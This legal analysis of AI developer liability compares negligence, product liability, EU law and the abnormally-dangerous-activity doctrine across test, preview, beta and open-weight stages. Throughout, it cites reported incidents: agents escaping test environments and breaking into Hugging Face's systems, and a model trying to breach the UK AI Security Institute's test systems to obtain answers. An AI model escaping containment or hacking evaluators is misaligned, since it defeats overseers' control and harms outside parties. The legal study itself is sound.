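In the terms of the Hand formula, a pause until the monitoring system covered the test would have been a fairly cheap precaution, and by July 7 the probability of another escape was obviously not small. Even causation looks manageable, given OpenAI's own estimate that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm in time. (US courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so a claimant might need its own expert to make the point.)

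A jury could still side with OpenAI, and the claims in the pending lawsuits are only allegations. California's attorney general says the company "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*). OpenAI replies that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem. But a victim with this evidence has a good chance of proving carelessness under the existing rule.

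The incident is therefore a weak argument for strict liability. Hugging Face's main obstacle is the economic-loss rule, and the usual form of strict liability for dangerous activities is also limited to physical harm. To let companies in Hugging Face's position recover the cost of responding to a break-in, a legislature would have to count that cost as damage.

### When the choice of rule decides the case

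Strict liability makes a difference once there are no warnings. In the first four rows of this table, a model under test wrecks the printer's presses.

| Facts | Negligence | Negligence with the milder malfunction rule | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff had seen agents escape, and testing went on | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| No warnings, but the developer skipped a precaution that was worth its cost | Developer pays if the printer can find the evidence | Developer probably pays | Developer pays |
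| No warnings, and the developer took every precaution that was worth its cost | Printer bears the loss | Jury could go either way, but should excuse the developer | Developer pays |
| The developer kept poor records and says little | Printer probably bears the loss | Developer probably pays | Developer pays |
| The model copies files and damages nothing | Printer bears the loss | Printer bears the loss | Printer probably bears the loss |

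The two rules disagree most clearly in the third row. It includes the developer that sensibly declines to spend $800,000 on a separate network. It also includes a developer that hires outside experts to attack its test environment, fixes everything they find and watches every run, but whose model still causes harm through a flaw nobody had discovered. Neither developer was negligent, so the printer pays for its own presses. Anyone who finds that unfair has a reason to want strict liability, and a malfunction rule wouldn't address it.

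The second and fourth rows are about evidence, and in those cases Ramakrishnan's rule would achieve much of what strict liability would. He accepts that it would bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability in practice. Juries may be reluctant to excuse a company whose model has wrecked a stranger's business, so careful developers would probably pay in some third-row cases too.

Neither negligence nor strict liability helps a printer that can't find out whose model attacked it. The public knows about the July break-in only because both companies chose to disclose it, and no policy then in force for frontier models would have required them to (Fortune, 2026). A developer that says nothing may never face a claim.

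### English law

An English court would ask much the same questions about duty, breach, foreseeability and causation, and it would also refuse most claims for purely financial loss. A victim might also sue for trespass to goods. In *Al-Masarir v. Saudi Arabia* (2026), a court held Saudi Arabia liable for infecting a critic's phones with spyware, but the infection was deliberate, and the UK Human Rights Blog reports no known case about unintentional access to a database. The main offense in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent, and Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the law when someone negligently or recklessly lets loose a system that hacks on its own.

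According to the blog, there is a case for broader strict liability, since a victim may be unable to prove what went wrong inside a model, but English judges are unlikely to create it because most of the incidents reported so far could support an ordinary negligence claim.

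## Does a beta label change what a developer owes its users?

A beta label changes fairly little. It can weaken a user's complaint that nobody warned them, and the terms that come with it can block some claims for lost money. It offers much less protection against a user's claim for physical injury, and the terms don't bind outsiders, who never accepted them. The label matters less than whether product liability, the nearest thing to a strict rule in current law, covers the software.

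### When AI software counts as a product

Product liability applies only to a business that sold or distributed a product. The law developed around objects such as cars and water heaters, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words or images as products. Chatbots are hard to classify because they are software that produces words.

The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal trial court in Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google, who argued that the app was a service. The judge held that the app was a product for the purposes of her claims about its design, including its failure to check users' ages and its characters' human mannerisms. Claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations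 fell outside product liability.

That line should be easier to draw for an agent that deletes files or operates machinery, because it causes harm directly, without first persuading anyone.

*Garcia* is a weak precedent, though. The judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so she assumed the mother's allegations were true. She later refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

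Courts disagree about whether other kinds of software are products. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals decision that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as one. In 2023, a federal judge in California held that some design features of social media platforms were products, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not. The state judge let negligence claims continue, and in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports. Claimants can therefore win without settling whether the software is a product.

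More rulings on chatbots are likely. A California court has grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Google is defending a suit over another user's suicide, and argued in May that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). All these cases concern chatbots on general release, but a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would be hard to limit to finished versions.

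### Which stages involve distribution

Even if every AI model were a product, a developer would not always face product liability. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, limits this liability to businesses that sell or "otherwise distribute" products. Internal tests don't meet this requirement because the model never leaves the company. Internal use for work doesn't meet it either. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model as its own sales agent on public message boards, where the model encourages a man's delusions about his brother until he attacks the brother. Although the model has dealt with the public, the developer hasn't sold or distributed it.

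Most outside evaluations also don't count as commercial distribution. In another of his examples, a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release but gives a copy to a trusted tester, and a criminal on the tester's staff steals it. He concludes that the developer didn't distribute the model commercially, so the victims would have to sue in negligence.

A public beta probably counts as commercial distribution, even if it is free. The *Restatement* includes businesses that provide products to promote their use or some other commercial activity, and a free beta is usually meant to win customers. Courts have also applied product liability to companies that rent out goods without selling them. A limited preview for paying partners looks similar, although a partner that loses only money would normally have to rely on its contract.

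Whether product liability applies to a model released with open weights depends on the developer's motive. A company might give a model away because cheap models increase demand for something else it sells, and Ramakrishnan thinks a court could arguably call that a commercial distribution. If the developer had no such motive, he thinks product liability almost certainly doesn't apply.

He is wary of extending the doctrine to cover these gaps, because product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. If it covered non-commercial releases, a hobbyist who downloaded a defective model and put it in a free app could be liable along with the developer.

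None of these distinctions depends on the word "beta". A developer can't avoid product liability by keeping the label on a product that anyone can use.

### What a beta notice can do

In case C, a user of a public beta is injured. Suppose the beta is an agent that controls the devices in people's homes. It switches on an electric heater next to a curtain, and the fire burns the user, her 15-year-old son and a neighbor. When the user signed up, she clicked "accept" on a notice that the agent was a beta, could make mistakes and came without a guarantee.

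The developer could first argue that it warned her. In Florida, according to the *Garcia* ruling, people can't win a failure-to-warn claim over a danger they already knew about, and they normally can't win one if they ignored the warning label. But a user can't learn from "this is a beta and may make mistakes" that the agent might start a fire. A warning also isn't a full defense to a claim of bad design. If the developer could cheaply have stopped the agent from turning on heaters at night, US courts will generally expect it to have done that instead of relying on a notice.

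The label may also matter in states that judge a product by whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. An ordinary consumer expects a beta to have more faults than a finished product, but I doubt many expect those faults to cause serious harm.

 

Assumption of risk is a difficult defense for the developer. Before general release, even the developer doesn't know most of what can go wrong, so it can hardly claim that the user knowingly accepted those risks. The defense is stronger if the user had already seen the agent misuse the heater and left them connected. Even then, courts in many states would only reduce her damages.

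The terms might also include a waiver of her right to sue. US courts often enforce waivers of negligence claims for optional activities such as skiing, even when someone is badly hurt, but they treat product liability differently. In *Westlye v. Look Sports* (1993), a skier who had signed an agreement accepting all the risks of his rented equipment was injured when the bindings failed to release. A California appeals court enforced the agreement against his negligence claim but not against his product liability claim. The *Restatement* applies the same rule to new products that injure people. So if the agent is a product, the user can probably sue despite the waiver, and if it isn't, the waiver might defeat her whole case.

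The waiver is weaker still against the other two victims, the son and the neighbor, because neither agreed to it. Even if the son had, minors can generally cancel contracts they have made. Some states let parents waive a child's claims in some settings, but many don't.

Waivers work best for financial losses and between companies. If the agent had only ordered $3,000 worth of heaters, a court might well enforce a cap on damages. The partner in case B, which loses a database during a limited preview, would usually be bound by the cap it had negotiated.

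Terms can also send a dispute to arbitration, where an arbitrator decides the claim instead of a jury. In 2023, a federal judge enforced arbitration agreements against four Tesla buyers who complained that the company's driver-assistance technology had not performed as promised (Carrier Management, 2023).

### Tesla's beta on public roads

Tesla is the closest real example of a company selling unfinished software that can injure people. For years it labeled parts of its driver-assistance software "beta" while customers used them on public roads. In 2023 it won the first US trial over a death linked to Autopilot, its system for steering and controlling speed (Fortune, 2023). The family argued that Autopilot was untested experimental technology that Tesla should not have sold.

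*Benavides v. Tesla* had the opposite outcome. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two bystanders, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Neither had accepted any of Tesla's terms.

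Judge Beth Bloom sent most of the case to trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Several of her reasons matter for AI betas:

- **The beta label.** The victims' side complained that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers that Autopilot was still in beta. A company that puts the label in small print may thus get little protection from it and hand the other side an argument.
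- **Instructions and warnings.** The car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom considered this an instruction, because it didn't mention the risk of injury or death if he failed to.
- **Hidden warnings.** The owner's manual did mention those risks, and McGee had not read it. That would normally have ended the claim about the manual, but it existed only in electronic form and an expert testified that it was hard to find. Bloom left it to the jury to decide whether that was Tesla's fault.
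- **Marketing.** Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom asked instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot was obvious, given its name and the company's claims about its safety.
- **Bystanders.** Florida courts let people sue over a failure to warn even if they weren't the ones using the product.

Tesla had also recorded McGee misusing the system. In three months of ownership, he had 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, after which he often stopped, put the car in park and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla didn't significantly restrict his use of it. The developer of an AI beta can see similar records. A developer that watches a user do something dangerous for weeks will have trouble blaming the user afterwards.

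Bloom rejected the claim that Autopilot had a manufacturing defect, the one type of product claim for which liability is strict in practice. A manufacturing defect is a fault in a particular item, and there was no evidence that McGee's copy of the software differed from what Tesla had intended. She was not persuaded by the victims' side's argument that mistakes in developing AI might count. Most people injured by a hosted model would face the same problem, since every user gets the same model. They would have to claim a bad design or an inadequate warning, which would mean proving something close to negligence.

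In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. Before the trial, Bloom had written that jurors could reasonably conclude Tesla had shown "reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and make more money (Fortune, 2025).

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups want the court to throw out the verdict, which they call an expansion of product liability law (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want it reversed, or the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court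 to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal appears to still be pending.

The jury considered the design, the marketing and the warnings together, so its verdict doesn't establish that a beta label is worthless. There may not be many more rulings to learn from. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that Tesla has since settled other cases before they reached a jury, including one over a pedestrian's death in June 2026 and one over a driver's death in September.

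### Product liability in the European Union

EU law is clearer on several of these questions. Directive 2024/2853, the new product liability directive, expressly defines software as a product. It applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after December 9, 2026, so a beta launched before then stays under the older rules.

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of business, whether or not the company charges for it, so a free public beta counts. Putting a product into service means first using it commercially in the EU when it has not already been placed on the market. That wording might cover a developer whose staff in Paris use an unreleased model for their work, but it fits a laboratory test less naturally.

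The beta notice does little to reduce the developer's liability under the directive. Courts must consider how a company presented the product, including its labels, when they decide how much safety people were entitled to expect. But according to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive also bars companies from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract, so the waiver wouldn't bind the user whose house burned.

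She would still have to prove that the agent was defective, which is why the UK Human Rights Blog calls this "qualified strict liability". But if she has a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume that the agent was defective if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles the rule that Ramakrishnan wants for negligence in the United States.

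The development-risk defense matters especially for new models. Under it, a developer isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so a developer can't use the defense just because it didn't look. The defect must also remain undiscoverable for as long as the developer controls the product. For a beta on the developer's own servers, the defense could end as soon as somebody discovers the defect, even if the beta began months earlier. Member states can exclude the defense under certain conditions.

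The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes an experimental model for research would normally be exempt. A company that releases weights to attract customers might not be, and some "open" models have licenses too restrictive to count as open source. A manufacturer that builds an exempt model into a commercial product can be liable for the model's defects, but the people who gave the model away can't.

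Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim, and neither could the printing company with the wrecked presses.

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. EU directives generally can't be enforced directly against private companies, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely mainly on that country's existing law. A separate EU proposal would have eased claims for AI harm more broadly, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

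The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't include software in its definition of a product, according to the UK Human Rights Blog. But the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the act.

### Testing under the EU's AI Act

Article 2 of the AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. This exempts developers only from the act's own requirements, so a developer whose laboratory test injures someone can still face a claim under national law. The exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

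Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are testing programs supervised by a public authority. These are unrelated to the isolated computers that OpenAI's agents escaped from. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the act, but it is still liable for damage to third parties.

Article 60 lets companies test certain high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, on real people outside a sandbox. The company needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of participants, who can withdraw at any time. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and a test can normally last no more than six months. The company remains liable under existing law for any damage the test causes.

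These conditions are far more demanding than a click on "accept". But Article 60 does not apply to all betas, and it would not cover most public chatbots. Both articles leave the choice between strict liability and negligence to other EU and national laws.

### The stages without a strict rule

The table below shows roughly which pre-release stages product liability covers. Where the entry in the US column is "probably" or "possibly", the claimant must also persuade the court that the software is a product.

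| Stage | US product liability | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | No | Probably not |
| Internal use for work | No | Possibly, if the use is in the EU |
| Outside evaluation | Generally no | Probably not |
| Limited preview | Probably, but not for purely financial loss | Probably, but not for a partner company's own losses |
| Public beta | Probably | Yes |
| Experimental open-weight release | Possibly, if the motive is commercial | Only if the release is commercial |

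In the United States, therefore, no established rule of strict liability covers internal tests, internal use for work, most outside evaluations or non-commercial releases of open weights. Product liability best protects people who chose to try a beta, but the outsiders in the July 2026 break-ins were victims of an internal test. Ramakrishnan mentions that courts could cover those outsiders without requiring proof of negligence by making developers vicariously liable for their models or by treating AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. He considers either one a fairly aggressive change to the law.

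## Is testing a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity in law?

No US court appears to have decided whether testing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, and most would probably rule today that it isn't. The strongest case for strict liability is an internal test of a dangerous ability, such as hacking, that harms an outsider. Even then, the outsider would have to show that such tests remain seriously risky when developers take reasonable care, and could normally recover only for physical harm.

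### From a leaking reservoir to six factors

The doctrine comes from the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). Rylands, a mill owner, had a reservoir dug above some disused mineshafts. Nobody realized that the shafts were badly filled in and led, through other old workings, to a mine that Fletcher ran. The water broke through and flooded the mine.

Fletcher lost in the first court but won on appeal in 1866, when Justice Blackburn ruled that anyone who keeps on their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" does so at their peril. The House of Lords agreed two years later, but Lord Cairns limited the rule to a "non-natural use" of land. According to Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability*, that phrase could mean a use that changes the land's natural state, an unusual use, or a use that doesn't suit the area.

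As the UK Human Rights Blog points out, a test environment that lets a hacking agent escape has a lot in common with the reservoir in Rylands v Fletcher. Under later English cases, the type of harm must be foreseeable, but the way it happens need not be. Not knowing about a software flaw might therefore be no defence, just as not knowing about the mineshafts under the reservoir was no defence in Rylands. But English courts now treat the rule in Rylands as a small branch of private nuisance, the tort that protects people's use of their land, so a company whose data is on rented servers would struggle to rely on it.

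Most American states accepted *Rylands* and turned it into a rule about dangerous activities. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors for judges to consider, which Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, sets out in full:

- **(a)** "existence of a high degree of risk of some harm" to other people, their land or their chattels (movable property). This is about how probable an accident is.
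- **(b)** "likelihood that the harm that results from it will be great". A rare accident can still count heavily if it would be a disaster.
- **(c)** "inability to eliminate the risk by the exercise of reasonable care". Most of the argument about AI is over this factor.
- **(d)** "extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage". Driving is common and blasting isn't.
- **(e)** "inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it is carried on". Dynamite is a bigger problem in a city than in a desert.
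- **(f)** the extent to which the activity's "value to the community is outweighed by its dangerous attributes". A judge may go easier on an industry that a town depends on.

The judge weighs these factors, not the jury. A claimant usually needs several of them but doesn't need all six.

Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and if, even after "all actors" have taken reasonable care, a foreseeable and "highly significant" risk of physical harm remains. The activity's value and location are no longer separate factors.

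The words "all actors" matter for hacking because they include the potential victims. If ordinary security on the victim's side would have stopped the model, the risk doesn't remain when everyone takes care. A developer couldn't make this argument about a model that breaks in through flaws nobody knew about.

### What judges have accepted and refused

The table gives some of the main American decisions.

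| Activity | Strict liability? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blasting in a residential area (*Opal v. Material Service Corp.*, 1956) | Yes | Dangerous however skilled the blaster |
| Test-firing rocket engines near homes (*Berg v. Reaction Motors*, 1962) | Yes | Damage can occur despite care |
| Trucking gasoline on a highway (*Siegler v. Kuhlman*, 1972) | Yes | An explosion can destroy the evidence of carelessness |
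| Storing explosives, which thieves then blew up (*Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund*, 1978) | Yes | Whoever stores explosives bears the risk, even of theft |
| Selling handguns (*Riordan v. International Armament*, 1985) | No | The danger lies in using them |
| Shipping a toxic chemical by rail (*Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid*, 1990) | No | Careful maintenance prevents leaks |
| Target practice in a gravel pit (*Miller v. Civil Constructors*, 1995) | No | Care can remove nearly all the risk |

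The rocket cases are the closest to AI testing. In *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion Co.* (1967), a California appeals court treated a rocket test as ultrahazardous after vibrations from the motor damaged a neighbor's well. The companies in these cases were developing technology of obvious national value, but they were still held strictly liable.

There seems to be no recent count of how often these claims succeed. Even scholars who disagree about the doctrine agree that judges are reluctant to extend it. Sykes, who thinks *Indiana Harbor* was decided correctly, describes modern American courts as resistant to expanding strict liability. *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) argues that the decision itself led courts to avoid the doctrine.

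### The leaking tank car

In January 1979, a railroad tank car holding 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, started leaking in a rail yard just south of Chicago. The authorities evacuated nearby homes. The state then ordered the small railroad that owned the yard to clean up, which cost it $981,022.75. The railroad sued American Cyanamid, which had made the chemical, leased the car and loaded it.

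The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable, mainly because a built-up suburb was the wrong place for such a cargo. The appeals court reversed that ruling, in an opinion by a leading figure in the economic analysis of law. Posner (1990), in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Negligence is the default rule. If people can prevent a type of accident by being careful, negligence works well enough, and there is no need to replace it.
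2. Care can't prevent some accidents, but people can still avoid them by doing the activity somewhere else, in another way or less often. Strict liability gives them a reason to consider this. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden, and the crowd that ran to help him trampled the crop. Balloonists of the time couldn't choose exactly where to land, however careful they were, but he could have flown outside the city.
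3. The acrylonitrile hadn't eaten through the tank. The lid on an outlet was broken, so somebody had been careless, and a well-maintained car would hardly ever leak.
4. The accident hadn't destroyed the evidence, as the gasoline explosion in *Siegler* had.
5. Sending the chemical around Chicago might not have helped. American rail lines meet in big cities, and a detour can mean a longer trip on worse track, with a higher chance of an accident.
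6. Cyanamid was the wrong defendant. The railroad's complaint was about moving the chemical through a city, and Cyanamid had only shipped it. Posner considered danger, in law, a property "not of substances, but of activities".

Sykes would have preferred a different reason for the same result. The railroad was in the business of moving such cars and was part of the contractual chain, so he thinks the court could have said that the railroad had assumed the risk. On that view, the railroad is more like the preview partner in case B than the printing company in case A. The outsiders were the people who had to leave their homes, and they weren't suing. A judge who wants to hold an AI developer strictly liable to outsiders could rely on this difference, although Posner's point about the broken lid would apply no matter who sued.

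### Can reasonable care make a test safe?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks a lot like the broken lid, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents escape and its monitoring system didn't cover the test. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to the word "rogue" because it distracts from the design of the test environment and management's decisions. The nonprofit LASST also blames the company's choices, but according to Lotz it sued under statutes on unfair competition and computer access, so its case may never test the doctrine of abnormal danger.

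These critics may well be right, but they are making a case for negligence. If better management would have prevented the break-in, then care can prevent such harm, which weakens the claim that testing is abnormally dangerous.

The opposing view is that even good management leaves a serious risk. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, starts from developers' own statements that models are getting better at hacking and that guardrails are bound to be imperfect. He concludes that nobody can fully remove the danger to other people's computers. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, compares AI to early nuclear power, whose makers also knew it could do great harm but did not fully understand how much. Weil's point about behavior that current science can't predict or prevent also supports this view.

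I don't think an imperfect safeguard is enough to make testing abnormally dangerous. Driving carefully also leaves some risk, and the *Restatement (Third)* requires the remaining risk to be highly significant. A claimant would need to know how often well-run tests go wrong, and no such figures are public. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behavior by agents, but we can't tell from that number alone how many harmed anybody or how many happened despite good precautions. The risk must also be foreseeable, so unpredictability can hurt the claimant's case, although foreseeability has been easier to show since July.

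The claim is stronger when good containment is very expensive. The original *Restatement* of 1938 referred to risks that remain despite the "utmost care", while the later versions refer to reasonable care. A developer could make most hacking tests nearly harmless to outsiders by running them on a physically separate network. If the network is cheap, failing to use it is negligent, and an injured outsider doesn't need strict liability. In the earlier example, the network costs $800,000 and reasonable care doesn't require it, so a 1-in-100 chance of $50 million in damage remains. A judge could call that risk highly significant, since either severity or likelihood can make it so. Isolation also isn't possible when testing how an agent behaves on the live internet.

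Weil adds in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts take a narrow view of what counts as careless. If someone runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, the court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. He expects courts to be just as unlikely to ask whether a developer should have trained and used a poorly understood model at all. In Posner's terms, whether to train and use the model is a choice about the activity itself, which strict liability would influence but negligence mostly wouldn't.

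A claimant might also try the old rules on animals. Someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable if it bites a neighbor. Open Casebook explains that owners of cattle can be strictly liable for the crops their animals eat, because they know that cattle wander. A model that regularly tries to get out of its test environment is more like cattle than explosives in this respect. The comparison would help the claimant because a farmer can't escape liability by proving that the fence was good. No court seems to have applied it to software.

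### Sellers and users

One of Ramakrishnan's two main objections from existing case law is that courts have generally refused to hold the sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to their users, strictly liable under this doctrine. According to the commentary to the *Restatement (Third)*, "it is not the sale of guns itself that is dangerous", but their improper use. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's supreme court likewise required a danger "inherent in the activity itself".

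This objection hardly applies to an internal test. The developer picks the task, runs the model and supplies the computers, so it is like the blaster rather than the company that sold the dynamite. Ramakrishnan's most persuasive examples against strict liability involve models that other people use. In one, a model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a crypto wallet. In another, a university adapts a model badly for diagnosing rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Holding a careful developer liable in either case would be odd, but neither case is very relevant to a test on the developer's own machines.

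The objection again applies in full when the weights are open. The developer in case D gave a tool to the public, and a criminal used it to attack a hospital. A claimant could cite *Yukon Equipment*, where thieves set off the explosion and the owner of the explosives still had to pay. But that owner was storing explosives, an activity courts already considered abnormally dangerous, and had not given them to the public. The case would better support a claim over physical damage done with weights stolen from an internal model.

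Outside evaluation complicates strict liability because the evaluator may be the user. According to Porcaro, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that a model had tried to break into the institute's own test systems to find the answers to an impossible task. If a model did this to a stranger's systems while a small nonprofit was testing it, the nonprofit might be strictly liable and the developer might not. Porcaro suggests holding the model's host and its user jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either. A developer that hosts the model would then be liable, but the nonprofit could still be liable for the full amount.

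### How common is the activity?

Ramakrishnan's other objection is that courts are reluctant to apply the doctrine to common activities, and under the *Restatement (Third)* they can't. He expects dangerous abilities to spread to many more developers, including foreign ones, citing Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's April 2026 prediction that Chinese open models would match the hacking skills of the company's newest model within a year and a half.

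Weil thinks training and deploying frontier models is "clearly" not common, at least with current technology, because it takes so much computing power. He concludes that the real dispute under the *Restatement (Third)* is whether the risk is serious enough even with reasonable care. He also accepts that applying the doctrine to AI would be a significant extension of existing law.

The answer depends a lot on how a judge describes the activity. Using AI is about as common as driving, but far fewer organizations test an unreleased model's hacking skills with its safeguards off.

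The trial judge in *Indiana Harbor* decided how common an activity was by how many people took part in it, not by how often they did it. Cyanamid argued that acrylonitrile shipments were common because they happened almost daily, but the judge replied that very few people shipped 20,000 gallons of it by tank car. Posner's opinion reversed the judgment, though Sykes notes that it said little about how this factor applied to the shipment. On the trial judge's approach, testing frontier models would be uncommon even if a handful of companies ran millions of tests a year.

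Developers have a better argument by analogy to electricity. The commentary to the *Restatement (Third)* treats power lines and gas mains as common even if a single company runs them, because they reach most people's homes. A public beta with millions of users fits this description well. An internal test doesn't, because the public isn't connected to it and gets only the product that may result. Blasting is likewise uncommon even though many people drive through the tunnels it helps create.

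Both of Ramakrishnan's objections are therefore weak when applied to internal tests today and much stronger for public betas and open weights. This may change if anyone can download a model as capable as today's best, because universities, security firms and hobbyists may then all run hacking tests on it. Open Casebook suggests that strict liability suits a new technology until people learn what precautions to expect, after which negligence could take over. The common-usage requirement could produce that shift without new legislation, but developers would struggle to predict when a judge would decide that testing had become common.

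### Where would the line go?

Supporters of strict liability could limit it to models with abnormally dangerous abilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw this line clearly. If courts decided that the ability to carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure autonomously and cause thousands of deaths was abnormally dangerous, they would still have to decide whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, was too. He thinks the important difference is how much serious harm each ability is likely to cause, which determines how good a reason the developer needs for releasing the model. Courts already weigh likely harm against the developer's reasons openly under negligence.

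Henson's main example is a widely used health-care program that predicts which patients need extra care, and that favored White patients over Black patients. She argues that it may well pass the six-factor test for abnormally dangerous activities. The program did real harm, but if it counts as abnormally dangerous, a great deal of ordinary software might too. She would also drop the common-usage and place factors for AI, which would remove two of the main limits on the doctrine. She would still limit strict liability to some uses of AI, and to injuries to people, land or personal property.

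A judge could look at what the developer does with a model instead of grading the model's abilities. Strict liability might then cover running an unreleased model as an agent on hacking tasks with its safeguards off. A developer's own records would usually show whether a test fits that description. The rule would cover OpenAI's July test but not an employee asking the same model to tidy a spreadsheet. This approach follows Posner's view that danger is a property of activities, not substances. It also lets a judge decide once whether a whole type of test is abnormally dangerous, whereas negligence requires a new judgment about reasonableness after every accident.

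Ramakrishnan's own malfunction rule would also be difficult to apply, because a court would have to decide which of a model's actions would be serious crimes if a person did them.

This reply works well for tests like the one in July, but less well for borderline cases. A judge would still have to decide which types of test to include, partly by asking how much harm they could do. A developer might leave one weak filter on and claim that the safeguards were never off. The rule would also miss a model that breaks out while doing something less obviously dangerous. I think these problems are tolerable for a narrow rule about testing, because courts deal with borderline cases in every area of law. Ramakrishnan's objection is much stronger against a rule for released models, whose users will use the same ability in many different ways.

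### The physical-harm requirement

Even if a judge agrees that a test was abnormally dangerous, strict liability normally covers only physical harm. Porcaro, who builds his case on OpenAI's break-ins, admits that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to bodily injury and property damage, not to financial loss or stolen data. He thinks they might extend it, especially if a cyberattack also causes physical damage. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* argues more broadly that software has long been hard to sue over because most tort liability applies to harm in the physical world.

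Sykes notes that strict liability generally covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. If a hacked company argues that tests of a model's hacking ability are abnormally dangerous because an escaped model could shut down a hospital, the developer will reply that stolen passwords are a different kind of harm. If the company instead argues that the danger is stolen passwords, it is relying on a danger that isn't physical.

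*Indiana Harbor* may offer a way around this. The railroad sued for the cost of a clean-up, but it lost for other reasons. Hugging Face similarly had to clean up its servers, but in the railroad's case acrylonitrile had contaminated soil and water, which is plainly physical damage. For the comparison to hold, a court would have to accept that altered software is damaged property in the same sense.

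The physical harm requirement excludes most incidents so far, because the known harm from internal tests has been to computers and data. Even if courts accepted everything Weil says about abnormal danger, the victims of those incidents would probably still get nothing unless courts also changed that requirement. A legislature could make both changes by statute.

### The four cases

The table applies the six factors to the four cases, assuming that the model in case A was being tested for its hacking skills.

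| Factor | A: internal test harms an outsider | B: preview harms a partner | C: public beta injures a user | D: criminal misuses open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) High risk of harm | Arguable; the rate is unknown | Usually not | Usually not | Depends on the model's abilities |
| (b) Harm likely to be great | Possibly | Mostly lost data or money | Sometimes, as in a house fire | Possibly |
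| (c) Risk remains despite reasonable care | Disputed | Usually not; the partner can restrict access | Usually not; the developer can restrict the agent | Yes, once the weights are out |
| (d) Not in common usage | Yes, for now | Probably | No | Less so as copies spread |
| (e) Wrong place | Arguably, if the computers can reach the internet | No | No | Hard to apply |
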